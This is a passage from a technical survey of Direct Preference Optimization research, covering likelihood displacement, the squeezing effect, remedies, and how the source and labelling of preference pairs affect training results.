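Here H_w and H_l are the sums of the model's internal representations over the tokens of the chosen and the rejected response. UltraFeedback pairs were ranked by this score, and models were trained on separate groups of 512 pairs. The higher the group's score, the more the likelihood of its chosen responses fell, and in the lowest-scoring group it rose. Groups ranked by edit distance showed no such pattern, so overlap in wording seems a poor guide to this effect in ordinary chat data.

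The score may work partly because it reflects response length. For Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the inner products between representations of different responses were positive, so the score tends to be higher when the rejected response is longer than the chosen one.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe another mechanism, which starts from the rejected response alone. Lowering one token's probability by gradient descent raises the logit of every other token in proportion to its current probability. The tokens that the model already favours therefore gain the most. Here is one large step against token D:

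| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80% |
| B | 20% | 14% |
| C | 9% | 6% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% |

D's probability was already close to zero, so nearly all of the 10 points A gained came from B and C. Ren and Sutherland call this the *squeezing effect*. They find that tokens like B and C lose the most probability when the rejected token is already unlikely, which is common in off-policy pairs, where other models or people wrote the responses.

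If B were the chosen token in the same position, the push on B would have the opposite side effects, and the two sets of side effects would cancel exactly. In longer responses, the pushes come after different words, so their side effects no longer cancel. A chosen response that the model didn't write also contains many tokens like B, which are reasonable but not the ones the model makes most likely.

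Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from HH or UltraFeedback, and tracked the probability of many kinds of response to 500 of the prompts. During DPO, the chosen responses, the rejected responses and rephrasings of both all became less likely. To find where the probability had gone, they added up the log-probabilities of the most likely next token at each position of the chosen response. Over eight epochs, this total rose from −113 to −63.

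The lost probability therefore goes largely to responses that were already likely, and also to responses that lie in the direction separating chosen from rejected. The responses in either group aren't necessarily good. Ren and Sutherland suspect that the increasing concentration of probability on the most likely tokens explains why some models repeat phrases after DPO.

The loss does little to prevent this because it depends only on the responses in the pairs. Pipano and colleagues prove that the same loss can be derived from a weaker RLHF objective, which penalizes departures from the reference policy only on responses in the data. If some unseen response has at least as high a reward as those in the data, the optimal policy for the weaker objective gives every response in the pairs at most 37% of its reference probability.

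### Training on refusals that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues also showed that displacement can undo safety training. They tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, refuse more often. Each model generated two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. The researchers preferred refusals to non-refusals and used a reward model to choose between two responses of the same type. They trained each model with DPO on 85% of the prompts and kept the rest for testing.

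On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The drops were similar on the test prompts. Nothing in the data rewarded compliance over refusal, and training had no other objective, such as helpfulness, to trade off against safety.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Such a pair resembles a preference for "No" over "Never". Training lowers the probability of one refusal relative to the other, and probability can move from both to a response that complies. When Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two non-refusals, the refusal rate dropped as it had on the full dataset. Breaking ties at random instead of with the reward model also made little difference, so poor choices by the reward model can't be the main cause.

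The models wrote these pairs themselves, so the rejected responses weren't especially unlikely before training. On-policy pairs may weaken the squeezing effect, but they don't prevent displacement. By contrast, the refusal rate didn't drop when Razin and colleagues used human-labelled responses from a varied set of other models.

### When a fall is harmless

A chosen response is only one of many good responses, and its probability is tiny, so a fall in that probability has no visible effect if the lost probability goes to equally good responses.

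The best policy can make a chosen response less likely. In the earlier example, where A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the best policy at β = 0.5 makes B less likely because C is better, even though B is the chosen response in any pair with A. Disagreement between people can also make a chosen response less likely without any fault in training. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a DPO step makes a response more likely only if its true chance of winning is higher than the model's implied chance. A response that people prefer 60% of the time will become less likely if the model's implied chance is 70%.

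DPO's record supports this view to some extent. Razin and colleagues point out that direct objectives have improved instruction following in many released models, which suggests that displacement is often benign there. The experiment by Pipano and colleagues is more direct, because it measured both the fall and the quality of the output. They compared DPO with SquaredPO, a loss that in effect raises β for a response as its probability falls, so that a response at a tenth of its reference probability has ten times the usual β. GPT-4 compared summaries from each trained model with those of the reference model:

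| Epochs | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

After one epoch of DPO, chosen responses had become less likely, with extreme drops for some, but the model's summaries were at least as good as the reference model's. With more training, chosen responses became even less likely and summary quality collapsed. SquaredPO may limit harmful changes of every kind, so this doesn't prove that the drop in likelihood caused the collapse in quality. SquaredPO also seems to limit useful changes, because its win rate stayed close to 50% throughout.

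The benign view is harder to defend for mathematics. Most chat prompts have many good answers, but a mathematics problem may have few correct solutions, so probability that moves away from a correct solution is more likely to go to a wrong one. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four papers from 2024 and 2025 that found DPO tends to lower performance on mathematics and reasoning. A fall in the chosen log-probability is therefore a reason to check the model's output, especially when few responses are acceptable.

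### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy adds a likelihood term that rewards the model for keeping the chosen response probable:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi(y_w \mid x)$$

DPOP, a DPO variant by Pal and colleagues, applies its penalty only when the chosen response is less likely under the trained policy than under the reference policy. Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on TL;DR with each of ten objectives. Chosen responses became less likely with DPO and more likely with all four objectives that explicitly protect their likelihood.

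This protection has drawbacks. When the gradients for the chosen and rejected responses overlap, raising the probability of the chosen response also tends to raise that of the rejected one. The term also trains the model to imitate the chosen responses, which is a poor goal if they are mediocre. For example, Gorbatovski and colleagues found that ORPO had a lower win rate when they kept its imitation term in the preference stage.

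Adding a likelihood term for the chosen responses does not protect all of the model's other abilities. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Ye Yuan (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 549 pairs about financial filings, using a length-normalised DPO loss with a likelihood term. The chosen responses stayed about as likely as before, and over 96% of the margin came from rejected responses becoming less likely. Accuracy at extracting fields from a filing barely changed. But accuracy at sorting questions into five categories, a task with no pairs in the data, fell from 93.8% to 63.6% on average over eight runs. The model often picked the wrong category or invented a new one. There was no run without the likelihood term, so the term's effect on this drop is unclear.

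A different approach weakens the push on the rejected response. ACPO (Asymmetric Constrained Preference Optimization), which Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, designed for models that process images and text, uses the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ACPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_w - \alpha\, r_l\big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{r_w - \delta\,(|y_w| + |y_l|)}{r_l}$$

where r_w and r_l are the implicit rewards and the target margin is δ times the combined length of the responses. Training treats α as a constant and limits it to between 0 and 1 (0.3 and 0.95 in the experiments). With δ = 0.1 and two 50-token responses, the target is 10. If the rewards are 4 and −12, the margin of 16 exceeds the target and α is 0.5, so the rejected response gets half its usual push relative to the chosen one. If the rewards are 4 and −4, the margin is below the target, and α is at its upper limit, which makes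 the loss almost the same as DPO's.

Huang and colleagues trained InternVL3-14B on about 320,000 preference pairs and tracked the average implicit rewards. Under DPO, the reward for chosen responses rose at first, then declined after about 1,000 steps, while under ACPO it stayed close to its peak.

| Objective | Final chosen reward | Final rejected reward | Final margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | about +2 | about −25 | about 27 |
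| ACPO | about +10 | about −20 | about 30 |

Even with DPO, the chosen responses ended up more likely than under the reference policy. Their likelihood fell from a peak during training, which isn't displacement as Razin and colleagues define it. On POPE, a test of whether models report objects that aren't in an image, the score was 88.5 before training, 86.9 after DPO and 89.2 after ACPO. But the DPO-Shift loss scored 89.0 with only about half of ACPO's gain in chosen reward, so the score doesn't rise in proportion to that reward. ACPO leaves rejected responses somewhat more likely than DPO does and relies more on the quality of the chosen ones, many of which were written by GPT-4o in this dataset. The pairs are private, so others can't repeat the experiment exactly.

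Filtering changes the data rather than the loss. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. DPO on these pairs raised the refusal rate by more than DPO with an added likelihood term did on all the pairs. Training on fewer pairs could by itself explain a smaller drop in refusals, but not a rise. Filtering did require discarding most of the dataset. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but beyond that the refusal rate fell again. Filtering also removes close pairs that might teach the model finer distinctions.

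Ren and Sutherland's remedy keeps all the pairs. They first fine-tune the model on both the chosen and the rejected responses, so that the rejected ones are no longer unlikely when DPO begins. Before DPO, the resulting model was worse than one trained the usual way, winning 47% of comparisons against it. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude 3.

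IPO's bounded target limits how far apart training tries to push the two responses, but both can still become less likely. Razin and colleagues found displacement with IPO too, in the single-token tests and on UltraFeedback. In the ACPO experiments, IPO's chosen reward hardly moved, so the bound can prevent a large fall, but the model also learns less. The size of the bound also depends on the software. Yuan and colleagues note that TRL, a widely used training library, computes the IPO loss from average log-probabilities per token. At β = 0.1, the target is then a gap of 5 nats per token instead of 5 nats for the whole response, which allows both responses' probabilities to fall much further.

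## Experiments on where the responses come from

An experimenter can keep the prompts and the loss fixed and change only who writes the responses. But a new writer changes several things at once, including the quality, style and variety of the responses and how likely the trained model is to produce them.

### Three ways to build a pair

In on-policy pairs, the model being trained writes both responses and a judge picks the better one. The two responses usually share a style, so style can't explain much of the preference. But if the model is weak, both responses are weak, so when an experiment compares on-policy pairs with other pairs, the quality of the responses often differs too.

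In off-policy pairs, other models or people write both responses, and a judge still labels each pair. If one writer is usually better, the chosen responses tend to share its habits. For each prompt, Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, had a reward model choose between a response from Gemma-2-9B-IT and one from Mistral-7B-Instruct. About 70% of the chosen responses came from Gemma, so features typical of Gemma's style were also typical of chosen responses.

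Strong-over-weak pairs need no judge. The chosen response always comes from the stronger of two models and the rejected response from the weaker one. This is cheap, but training then treats every habit that distinguishes the two models as a reason for the preference. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derived the optimum for this case. If the chosen responses come from a distribution π_w and the rejected ones independently from π_l, the DPO loss is lowest at

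$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose 40% of the stronger model's responses contain an emoji, 10% of the weaker model's do, and the models don't differ otherwise. The odds of an emoji are then six times as high among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones. At β = 1, the optimal policy has six times the reference policy's odds of using an emoji. At β = 0.1, it has 6¹⁰ (about 60 million) times the reference policy's odds. Real training stops long before reaching this optimum, but it moves the policy in the same direction.

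The trained model can also write both responses under different conditions, which keeps the style constant while making one response reliably better. *P²-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model that answers questions about images. The model writes the chosen response from the image plus a crop of the relevant region, and the rejected response from the image with that region partly erased.

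### On-policy against off-policy pairs

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar and colleagues, 2024) concludes that methods that sample from the policy are generally preferable, according to Sun, Li and colleagues (2025). Their own experiments, in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, suggest that this holds for some models but not others.

They trained three models with two rounds of DPO. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already been through RLHF, Zephyr 7B had only had supervised fine-tuning, and Phi-2 was a 2.7-billion-parameter pretrained model that they fine-tuned themselves. In each round, the model learned either from UltraFeedback's existing responses or from two new responses it generated to the same prompts. A small preference model, PairRM, labelled the pairs in both cases. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval.

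| Round 1 | Round 2 | Llama 3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| UltraFeedback | – | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own | – | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own | UltraFeedback | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Own | Own | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

In the first round, Llama 3 gained three times as much from its own pairs as from UltraFeedback, while Zephyr gained less than half as much from its own pairs as from UltraFeedback. Zephyr did best by far when trained on UltraFeedback first and its own pairs second. The differences for Phi-2 are hard to interpret, because a 5% win rate on 805 prompts has a margin of error of about 1.5 points.

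Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. In the first, which they call preference injection, the model rarely writes a good response, so it learns little from comparing its own responses and needs varied pairs from other sources. In the second, preference fine-tuning, it already writes decent responses and benefits most from training on high-quality ones.

To test whether diversity and quality mattered, and not just whether the pairs were on-policy, Zephyr was also trained on pairs written by Llama 3. These were off-policy for Zephyr, but better and less diverse than UltraFeedback's responses. Starting from the fine-tuned model, Zephyr gained 12.7 points from UltraFeedback, 5.4 from Llama 3's pairs and 5.6 from its own. After a round on UltraFeedback, the gains from the same three sources were 3.0, 8.6 and 12.5 points. Llama 3's pairs thus helped about as much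 as Zephyr's own in the first round and fell between the other two in the second. The evidence on diversity is weaker than the evidence on quality, because diversity was measured by the difference in log-probability between the two responses in a pair, which is a poor measure of how varied the whole dataset is.

### Locating the boundary between the stages

Sun and colleagues wanted to predict which data a model needs. They imagine an ideal text distribution whose log-probabilities reproduce the preference model's preferences, and ask whether the current policy or the existing dataset is closer to it. Neither distance can be computed, but if each source gives its own responses a higher probability than the other source's, the closer source is the one whose responses win more comparisons.

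The test takes 2,000 prompts and compares each of the policy's two responses with each of the dataset's two. If the policy wins more than half of the comparisons, it should train on its own pairs, and otherwise on the existing ones. This costs about 3% as much as one epoch of training on the full dataset. Llama 3 won 62% of its comparisons at the start, Zephyr 40% and Phi-2 23%. After a round on UltraFeedback, Zephyr won 66%. (The paper prints the formula for this score the wrong way up, but its conclusions and numbers fit this reading.)

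The test picked the better data in eight of the nine comparisons in the table. It failed for Zephyr after a round of training on its own pairs. Zephyr's responses won 58% of the time, but the model then gained more from UltraFeedback. A second evaluation, which corrected for length, gave Zephyr's responses a win rate of 46%, so the two judges disagreed about which source was better. Six more comparisons with Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B all fit the rule, though every win rate was below 10%. With the SLiC-HF loss, eight of nine comparisons fit. In the exception, Llama 3 was trained on UltraFeedback and then on its own pairs, and its score fell to 12.7%, roughly half what it was before any training.

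As Sun and colleagues acknowledge, the same model can be in either stage, depending on the existing dataset and the preference model. The test only measures which source's responses the preference model prefers, so its success suggests that quality explains much of the on-policy advantage. Quality might even explain why Zephyr gained more in the second round from its own pairs than from Llama 3's. By then, PairRM preferred Zephyr's responses to UltraFeedback's slightly more often than it had preferred Llama 3's to UltraFeedback's.

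### Better chosen responses or worse rejected ones

Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of the chosen responses matters most. In their formula, a response gains probability if it is more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. Where chosen responses are rare, the ratio of chosen to rejected frequency is already close to zero, so making the rejected responses worse there barely changes the optimum. Making the chosen responses better has more effect because it changes which responses gain probability.

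The experiment used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. Each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts had five responses, which a reward model ranked from best to worst. The experiment then varied either the preferred or the rejected response in each pair while keeping the other fixed.

| Chosen / rejected | Mean reward, chosen | Mean reward, rejected | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | GSM8K |
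|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | – | 12.7% | 76.8% |
| Best / worst | −0.93 | −8.54 | 36.5% | 80.4% |
| Best / low | −0.93 | −4.90 | 34.5% | 80.8% |
| Best / medium | −0.93 | −4.18 | 34.2% | 80.2% |
| Best / high | −0.93 | −3.22 | 33.6% | 79.0% |
| High / worst | −3.22 | −8.54 | 30.9% | 79.5% |
| Medium / worst | −4.18 | −8.54 | 26.7% | 78.6% |
| Low / worst | −4.90 | −8.54 | 25.8% | 79.3% |

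Improving the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval. Worsening the rejected response from high to worst added 2.9, although it changed the reward more. Improving the chosen response also widens the gap between it and the rejected one, but that can't explain the gain. Training on the best/high pairs, which have a smaller gap than the low/worst pairs, gave a score almost 8 points higher.

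Another set of experiments more directly separates the effect of the chosen responses' reward from the effect of the reward gap between chosen and rejected responses. With the gap held at about 3.5, raising the mean reward of the chosen responses from −5.15 to −2.98 increased the win rate from 24.3% to 33.0%. With identical chosen responses, widening the gap from 1.9 to 3.5 added only 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 in a lower-quality set added 0.8.

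The effect is much clearer on AlpacaEval than on mathematics, where replacing low-quality chosen responses with the best ones added about 1 point. A reward model selected the best responses and a language model judged the results, so part of the effect may come from preferences the two models share.

A few on-policy responses still helped when the chosen responses were good. Pan and colleagues had the trained model write eight responses to each of 10% of the prompts and put the highest-scoring one into the pair. This raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%. With poorer chosen responses the gain was at most 2 points, and using 20% of the prompts was no better than using 10%. Their published algorithm uses the model's response as the chosen one whenever it outscores the original, so better chosen responses may account for part of the gain.

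### Online DPO as fine-tuning

Pan and colleagues also analyse a version of online DPO in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the current policy generates the rejected ones. They show that it nearly reduces to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses.

While the reward margins are small, every pair has a gradient weight of about one half. The downward push on the rejected responses is then an average of ∇ log π over responses from the policy itself, and this average is exactly zero:

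$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta\, 1 = 0$$

Pushing down a random sample of the policy's own responses has no average effect, because the probabilities must still add up to 1. The upward push on the chosen responses remains. The next term in the approximation adds a weak pull towards the reference policy:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(y_w \mid x)\big] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)\Big)$$

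With the best responses from UltraFeedback, online DPO scored 37.6% on AlpacaEval and plain fine-tuning scored 35.8%. On four other benchmarks, their scores were within a point of each other. Online DPO was slightly ahead in nine of ten comparisons across two datasets, so the rejected responses may contribute a little. The approximation gets worse as the margins grow, because the weight then differs between pairs.

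### Weak pairs that improve a stronger model

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) show in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that DPO can make a model better than the chosen responses it is trained on, so DPO does not always work like fine-tuning on those responses. Their hypothesis is that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even when both are worse than what it already writes.

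They first removed every UltraFeedback response from a model about as good as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or better. They then trained two Llama models on the remaining data, using either DPO on the pairs or supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks.

| Model | Before | Fine-tuning on chosen | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
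| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

Imitating the weak responses made both models worse, while DPO on pairs with the same chosen responses made them slightly better.

A simpler experiment counted bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used an average of 5.9 per response. Fine-tuning on responses with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which the preferred response had three headings and the rejected one had two raised it to 81, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. The model had learned to use more headings, but the pairs did not indicate where to stop. The average was 1.1 when the preference was reversed and 6.1 when both responses had three headings.

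For a realistic test, Geng and colleagues started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which Pan and colleagues also used. They built about 265,000 strong-over-weak pairs from small models of the same family. They then compared average scores across 11 benchmarks with those of the released Tülu model, whose pairs came from models of up to 72 billion parameters and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgements.

| Pairs | Average of the chosen responses' source | Average after DPO | GSM8K after DPO |
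|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 | 76.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 81.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 83.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | Mixed | 63.0 | 84.2 |

The Qwen 3B result is the most striking, but the pairs from Qwen 1.5B are more convincing evidence for the hypothesis. Qwen 1.5B scores 66.2 on GSM8K, about 10 points below the Tülu model, and training on its responses still raised the Tülu model's score by almost 4 points. Qwen 3B matches the Tülu model on average, but it scores 63.1 on the MATH benchmark against the Tülu model's 31.2, so in competition mathematics the Tülu model was learning from a stronger source.

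Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier. A student learns to prefer one teacher's labels to those of a less accurate teacher. On average, each update moves the student's parameters in the direction

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

where θ_c and θ_r are the parameters of the better and the worse teacher. The better teacher is closer to the truth, so this difference points partly towards the truth, however bad both teachers are. It also contains the teachers' errors, which do harm if they resemble the student's own. With thousands of parameters, randomly chosen errors are almost unrelated. An 80% accurate student improves with at least 90% of teacher pairs that are 70% and 60% accurate, once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. Language models trained on similar text probably share many errors, so the theorem is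 a more optimistic case than real training.

The student learns whatever distinguishes the two sources, including undesirable traits. Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, that is, users can more easily trick it into answering unsafe requests. When the Tülu model was trained to prefer Qwen 3B's responses to Qwen 1.5B's, its average resistance to jailbreaks fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on the original Tülu pairs also lowered it, to 79.1.

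### Where the two findings conflict

The two papers mostly answer different questions. Pan and colleagues ask whether improving the chosen or the rejected response helps more, and Geng and colleagues ask whether the chosen response has to be better than the trained model's own. Improving the chosen responses can help even if weak ones are enough for some improvement.

The formula from Pan and colleagues predicts delta learning. Suppose every response is either good or bad, and the model being trained writes a good one 60% of the time. The chosen responses are good 50% of the time and the rejected ones 40%. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses would pull the model down towards 50%. The DPO optimum at β = 1 multiplies the model's odds of a good response by 1.5, which raises its rate to 69%, and a smaller β raises it further. The optimum can therefore be better than the chosen responses. Pan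 and colleagues suggest that the quality of the chosen responses limits it, which is true when the reference policy writes the rejected responses and β = 1, because the optimum is then exactly the distribution of the chosen responses.

Similarly, the reduction to fine-tuning holds only if the policy itself writes the rejected responses, because otherwise the downward push does not average out. Geng and colleagues ran an experiment close to this case, with weak chosen responses. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer a 3B Llama model's responses to its own, and its average score fell from 63.9 to 63.2. When they reversed the preference, it rose to 64.3.

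The results still conflict on how much better chosen responses help. Geng and colleagues found that once the chosen responses were about as good as the Tülu model's own, better ones hardly raised the average benchmark score, while Pan and colleagues found large gains from the same starting model. The choice of benchmark explains some of this difference, since a 10.7-point gain on AlpacaEval alone would raise an 11-benchmark average by only about 1 point. But even on AlpacaEval, training on pairs with Qwen 3B's responses as chosen gave 36.1%, compared with 32.8% for the original Tülu pairs, even though GPT-4o rated the original chosen responses higher. Picking the best response to each prompt, as Pan and colleagues did, may have a different effect from switching to a better model.

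High-quality chosen responses aren't sufficient either. When Geng and colleagues paired chosen responses from Qwen 72B with rejected ones from Qwen 32B or 14B, DPO made the Tülu model worse. Both the chosen and rejected responses became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was unlearning good behaviour, because even the rejected responses were much better than its own.

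### Useful and incidental differences

Huang and Goyal try to measure how much of the difference between two responses is worth learning. Their score, the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM), is

$$\mathrm{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

The numerator represents the useful difference between the two responses and grows with r_Δ, the amount by which a reward model scores the chosen response higher. The denominator represents their total difference. It is the sum of e_Δ, the number of token edits that turn one response into the other, and p_Δ, the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference policy. A pair with a reward gap of 0.03, 400 edits and a log-probability difference of 50 nats scores 1.7 × 10⁻⁵. With 200 edits, it would score 3.0 × 10⁻⁵. Adding edits to nats is arbitrary, and the edits usually make up most of the sum.

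They trained LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct on pairs from different sources, using UltraFeedback prompts. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval:

| Pairs | Labels | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12.6% | 14.2% |
| Both from the trained model | Reward model | 22.4% | 22.8% |
| Both from Gemma | Reward model | 15.9% | 24.6% |
| Both from Mistral | Reward model | 15.5% | 19.4% |
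| One each from Gemma and Mistral | Reward model | 14.1% | 20.0% |
| One each from Gemma and Mistral | Gemma always chosen | 13.3% | 10.3% |

Pairs from a single source had the highest DCRM and mostly the best results. However, the comparison favours these pairs because Huang and Goyal built them from the best and worst of five responses, but used only one response from each model for the mixed pairs.

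Across many datasets, the gain on AlpacaEval had a correlation of 0.59 with average DCRM, compared with 0.43 for the reward gap alone, −0.51 for edit distance and −0.55 for the log-probability difference. Average DCRM therefore accounts for about a third of the variation in gains. The gains levelled off at high DCRM.

Choosing the pair with the highest DCRM from an existing pool of responses also raised the AlpacaEval score in all six reported settings for the two models, by between 0.05 and 4.5 points. In an ablation on LLaMA 2's own responses, the reward gap mattered most. Removing it lowered the win rate from 22.4% to 14.8%. Removing edit distance raised the win rate to 24.0% but lowered the other three scores.

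With fixed labels, the Gemma-over-Mistral pairs left the two models below their starting point on six of eight benchmark scores. This seems to contradict the success of strong-over-weak pairs in the experiments by Geng and colleagues. One likely reason is that the preferred response was less reliably the better one in the Gemma and Mistral pairs. The fixed order matched GPT-4o's ranking for about 80% of the Qwen pairs, but it matched the reward model's ranking for only about 70% of the Gemma and Mistral pairs. Relabelling the same responses with the reward model nearly doubled LLaMA 3.2's win rate.

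Style is another likely reason. Qwen 3B and 1.5B belong to one family, while Gemma and Mistral come from different developers and have different styles. Gemma's responses contained more emojis, for instance, and so did the models' responses after training. Huang and Goyal asked GPT-4o-mini to name the three most prominent differences between responses before and after training. For LLaMA 2 with fixed labels, only 19% of these differences were improvements in relevant qualities such as helpfulness, compared with 30% after training on its own pairs. Neither team tried the other's sources, so it isn't clear how much each reason contributes.

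### Evidence about coverage

The theory of coverage predicts that a model which rarely writes good responses will learn little from its own pairs, and will learn more from them as it improves. Zephyr's results fit this prediction well. Training on its own pairs added 5.6 points at the start and 12.5 after a round of training on UltraFeedback. The weakest models also gained more from UltraFeedback than from their own pairs. The advantage of having higher-quality chosen responses fits the theory too, because good responses can contain methods and details that never appear in weak ones.

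A stricter version of the theory fails. Pan and colleagues state a theorem that a DPO step doesn't change the probability of a good response that appears in no pair, but their proof assumes the policy's log ratio can be adjusted separately for each response, which isn't true of a language model. The Tülu model became better at mathematics than the model that wrote its chosen responses, so it must have generalised beyond the pairs. Song and colleagues' example of three responses on a line shows how this can happen.

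Generalising beyond the pairs doesn't always improve responses, as the 81 headings show. The pairs covered responses with two or three headings, and nothing in them discouraged the model from using far more. Weak pairs may therefore work best when they differ in a quality, such as correctness, that can increase without becoming harmful.

None of these experiments measured coverage, meaning how much of the policy's possible output the pairs include. Changing the source of the responses also changed their quality and style, and either change could produce similar results. A direct test would vary coverage while holding quality and style constant.

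## Experiments on who labels the pairs and how noisy the labels are

If the responses stay fixed, changing the labeller changes only which response in each pair is marked as chosen. The labeller can be a crowd worker, an expert, a large or small language model, or a reward model.

Human annotators are expensive and make mistakes even when they are careful. Strong language models cost much less. The GPT-4o judgements for the roughly 273,000 Tülu 3 pairs cost about 4 cents a pair. But a model's biases as a judge, such as favouring padding and formatting, can carry over into the labels.

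Some data described as human preferences came from a model. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes UltraFeedback as human annotations, although GPT-4 scored its responses.

### The same pairs with different labels

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, tested whether a very small model can replace human labellers. They trained reward models of 125 million and 500 million parameters on 30% of each dataset's labels, which took about 40 minutes on average. They then used these models to label the remaining 70% of the pairs, and trained much larger models on those pairs with either the original labels or the new ones.

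A third version weighted each pair by the small model's confidence, 2σ(g) − 1, where g is the gap between its scores for the two responses. A gap of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.05, and a gap of 3 gives 0.91. The table shows how often a separate reward model scored the trained model's response above the response from the fine-tuned model it started from, averaged over HH, TL;DR and UltraFeedback. rDPO is a version of DPO that corrects for label noise.

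| Trained model | Objective | Original labels | Small model's labels | Small model's labels, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 13B | DPO | 58.4% | 57.9% | 60.3% |
| OPT 13B | IPO | 58.3% | 57.9% | 61.5% |
| OPT 13B | rDPO | 56.3% | 55.5% | 62.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | DPO | 73.7% | 74.8% | 75.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | IPO | 74.6% | 73.7% | 77.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | rDPO | 73.5% | 74.6% | 77.3% |

Averaged over all six rows, the small models' labels did about as well as the original labels (65.7% against 65.8%), and weighting the pairs raised the average to 69.1%. With the original labels, the three objectives averaged between 64.9% and 66.4%, so weighting mattered more than the choice of objective.

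The small models' labels did surprisingly well, given that they matched the human labels on only 63% to 69% of the HH pairs. One likely reason is that a small model learns the general pattern in the human labels but not each annotator's mistakes, so its labels are more consistent. Many of the disagreements are probably also on pairs of responses that are close in quality, where either label does little harm.

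These results should be read with caution. The "original" labels for UltraFeedback came from GPT-4, so only two of the three datasets compare a small model with people. Each result is from a single run, and the results vary a lot. With human labels on HH, for example, OPT scored 71.5% at 1.3 billion parameters and 55.1% at 2.7 billion. Afzali and colleagues also first fine-tuned each model on the responses its labeller had chosen, so the starting point changed with the labeller, and a worse starting point is easier to beat. The evaluator was a reward model too, so it may favour the same responses as the small labellers.

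### Expert speech as the chosen response

Experts often supply the responses as well as the judgement. In *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) used recordings of human speakers as the chosen responses and the model's own speech as the rejected ones, so the study tests expert demonstrations rather than expert labels. They trained CosyVoice, a text-to-speech model with 300 million parameters, and measured how many words a speech recogniser got wrong.

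Before training, the error rate was 3.87%. DPO raised it to 4.59% at β = 0.1 and to 29.78% at β = 0.01. Trained on the same pairs, the pointwise objectives APO-Zero and NCA lowered it slightly, to between 3.67% and 3.77%, at both values of β.

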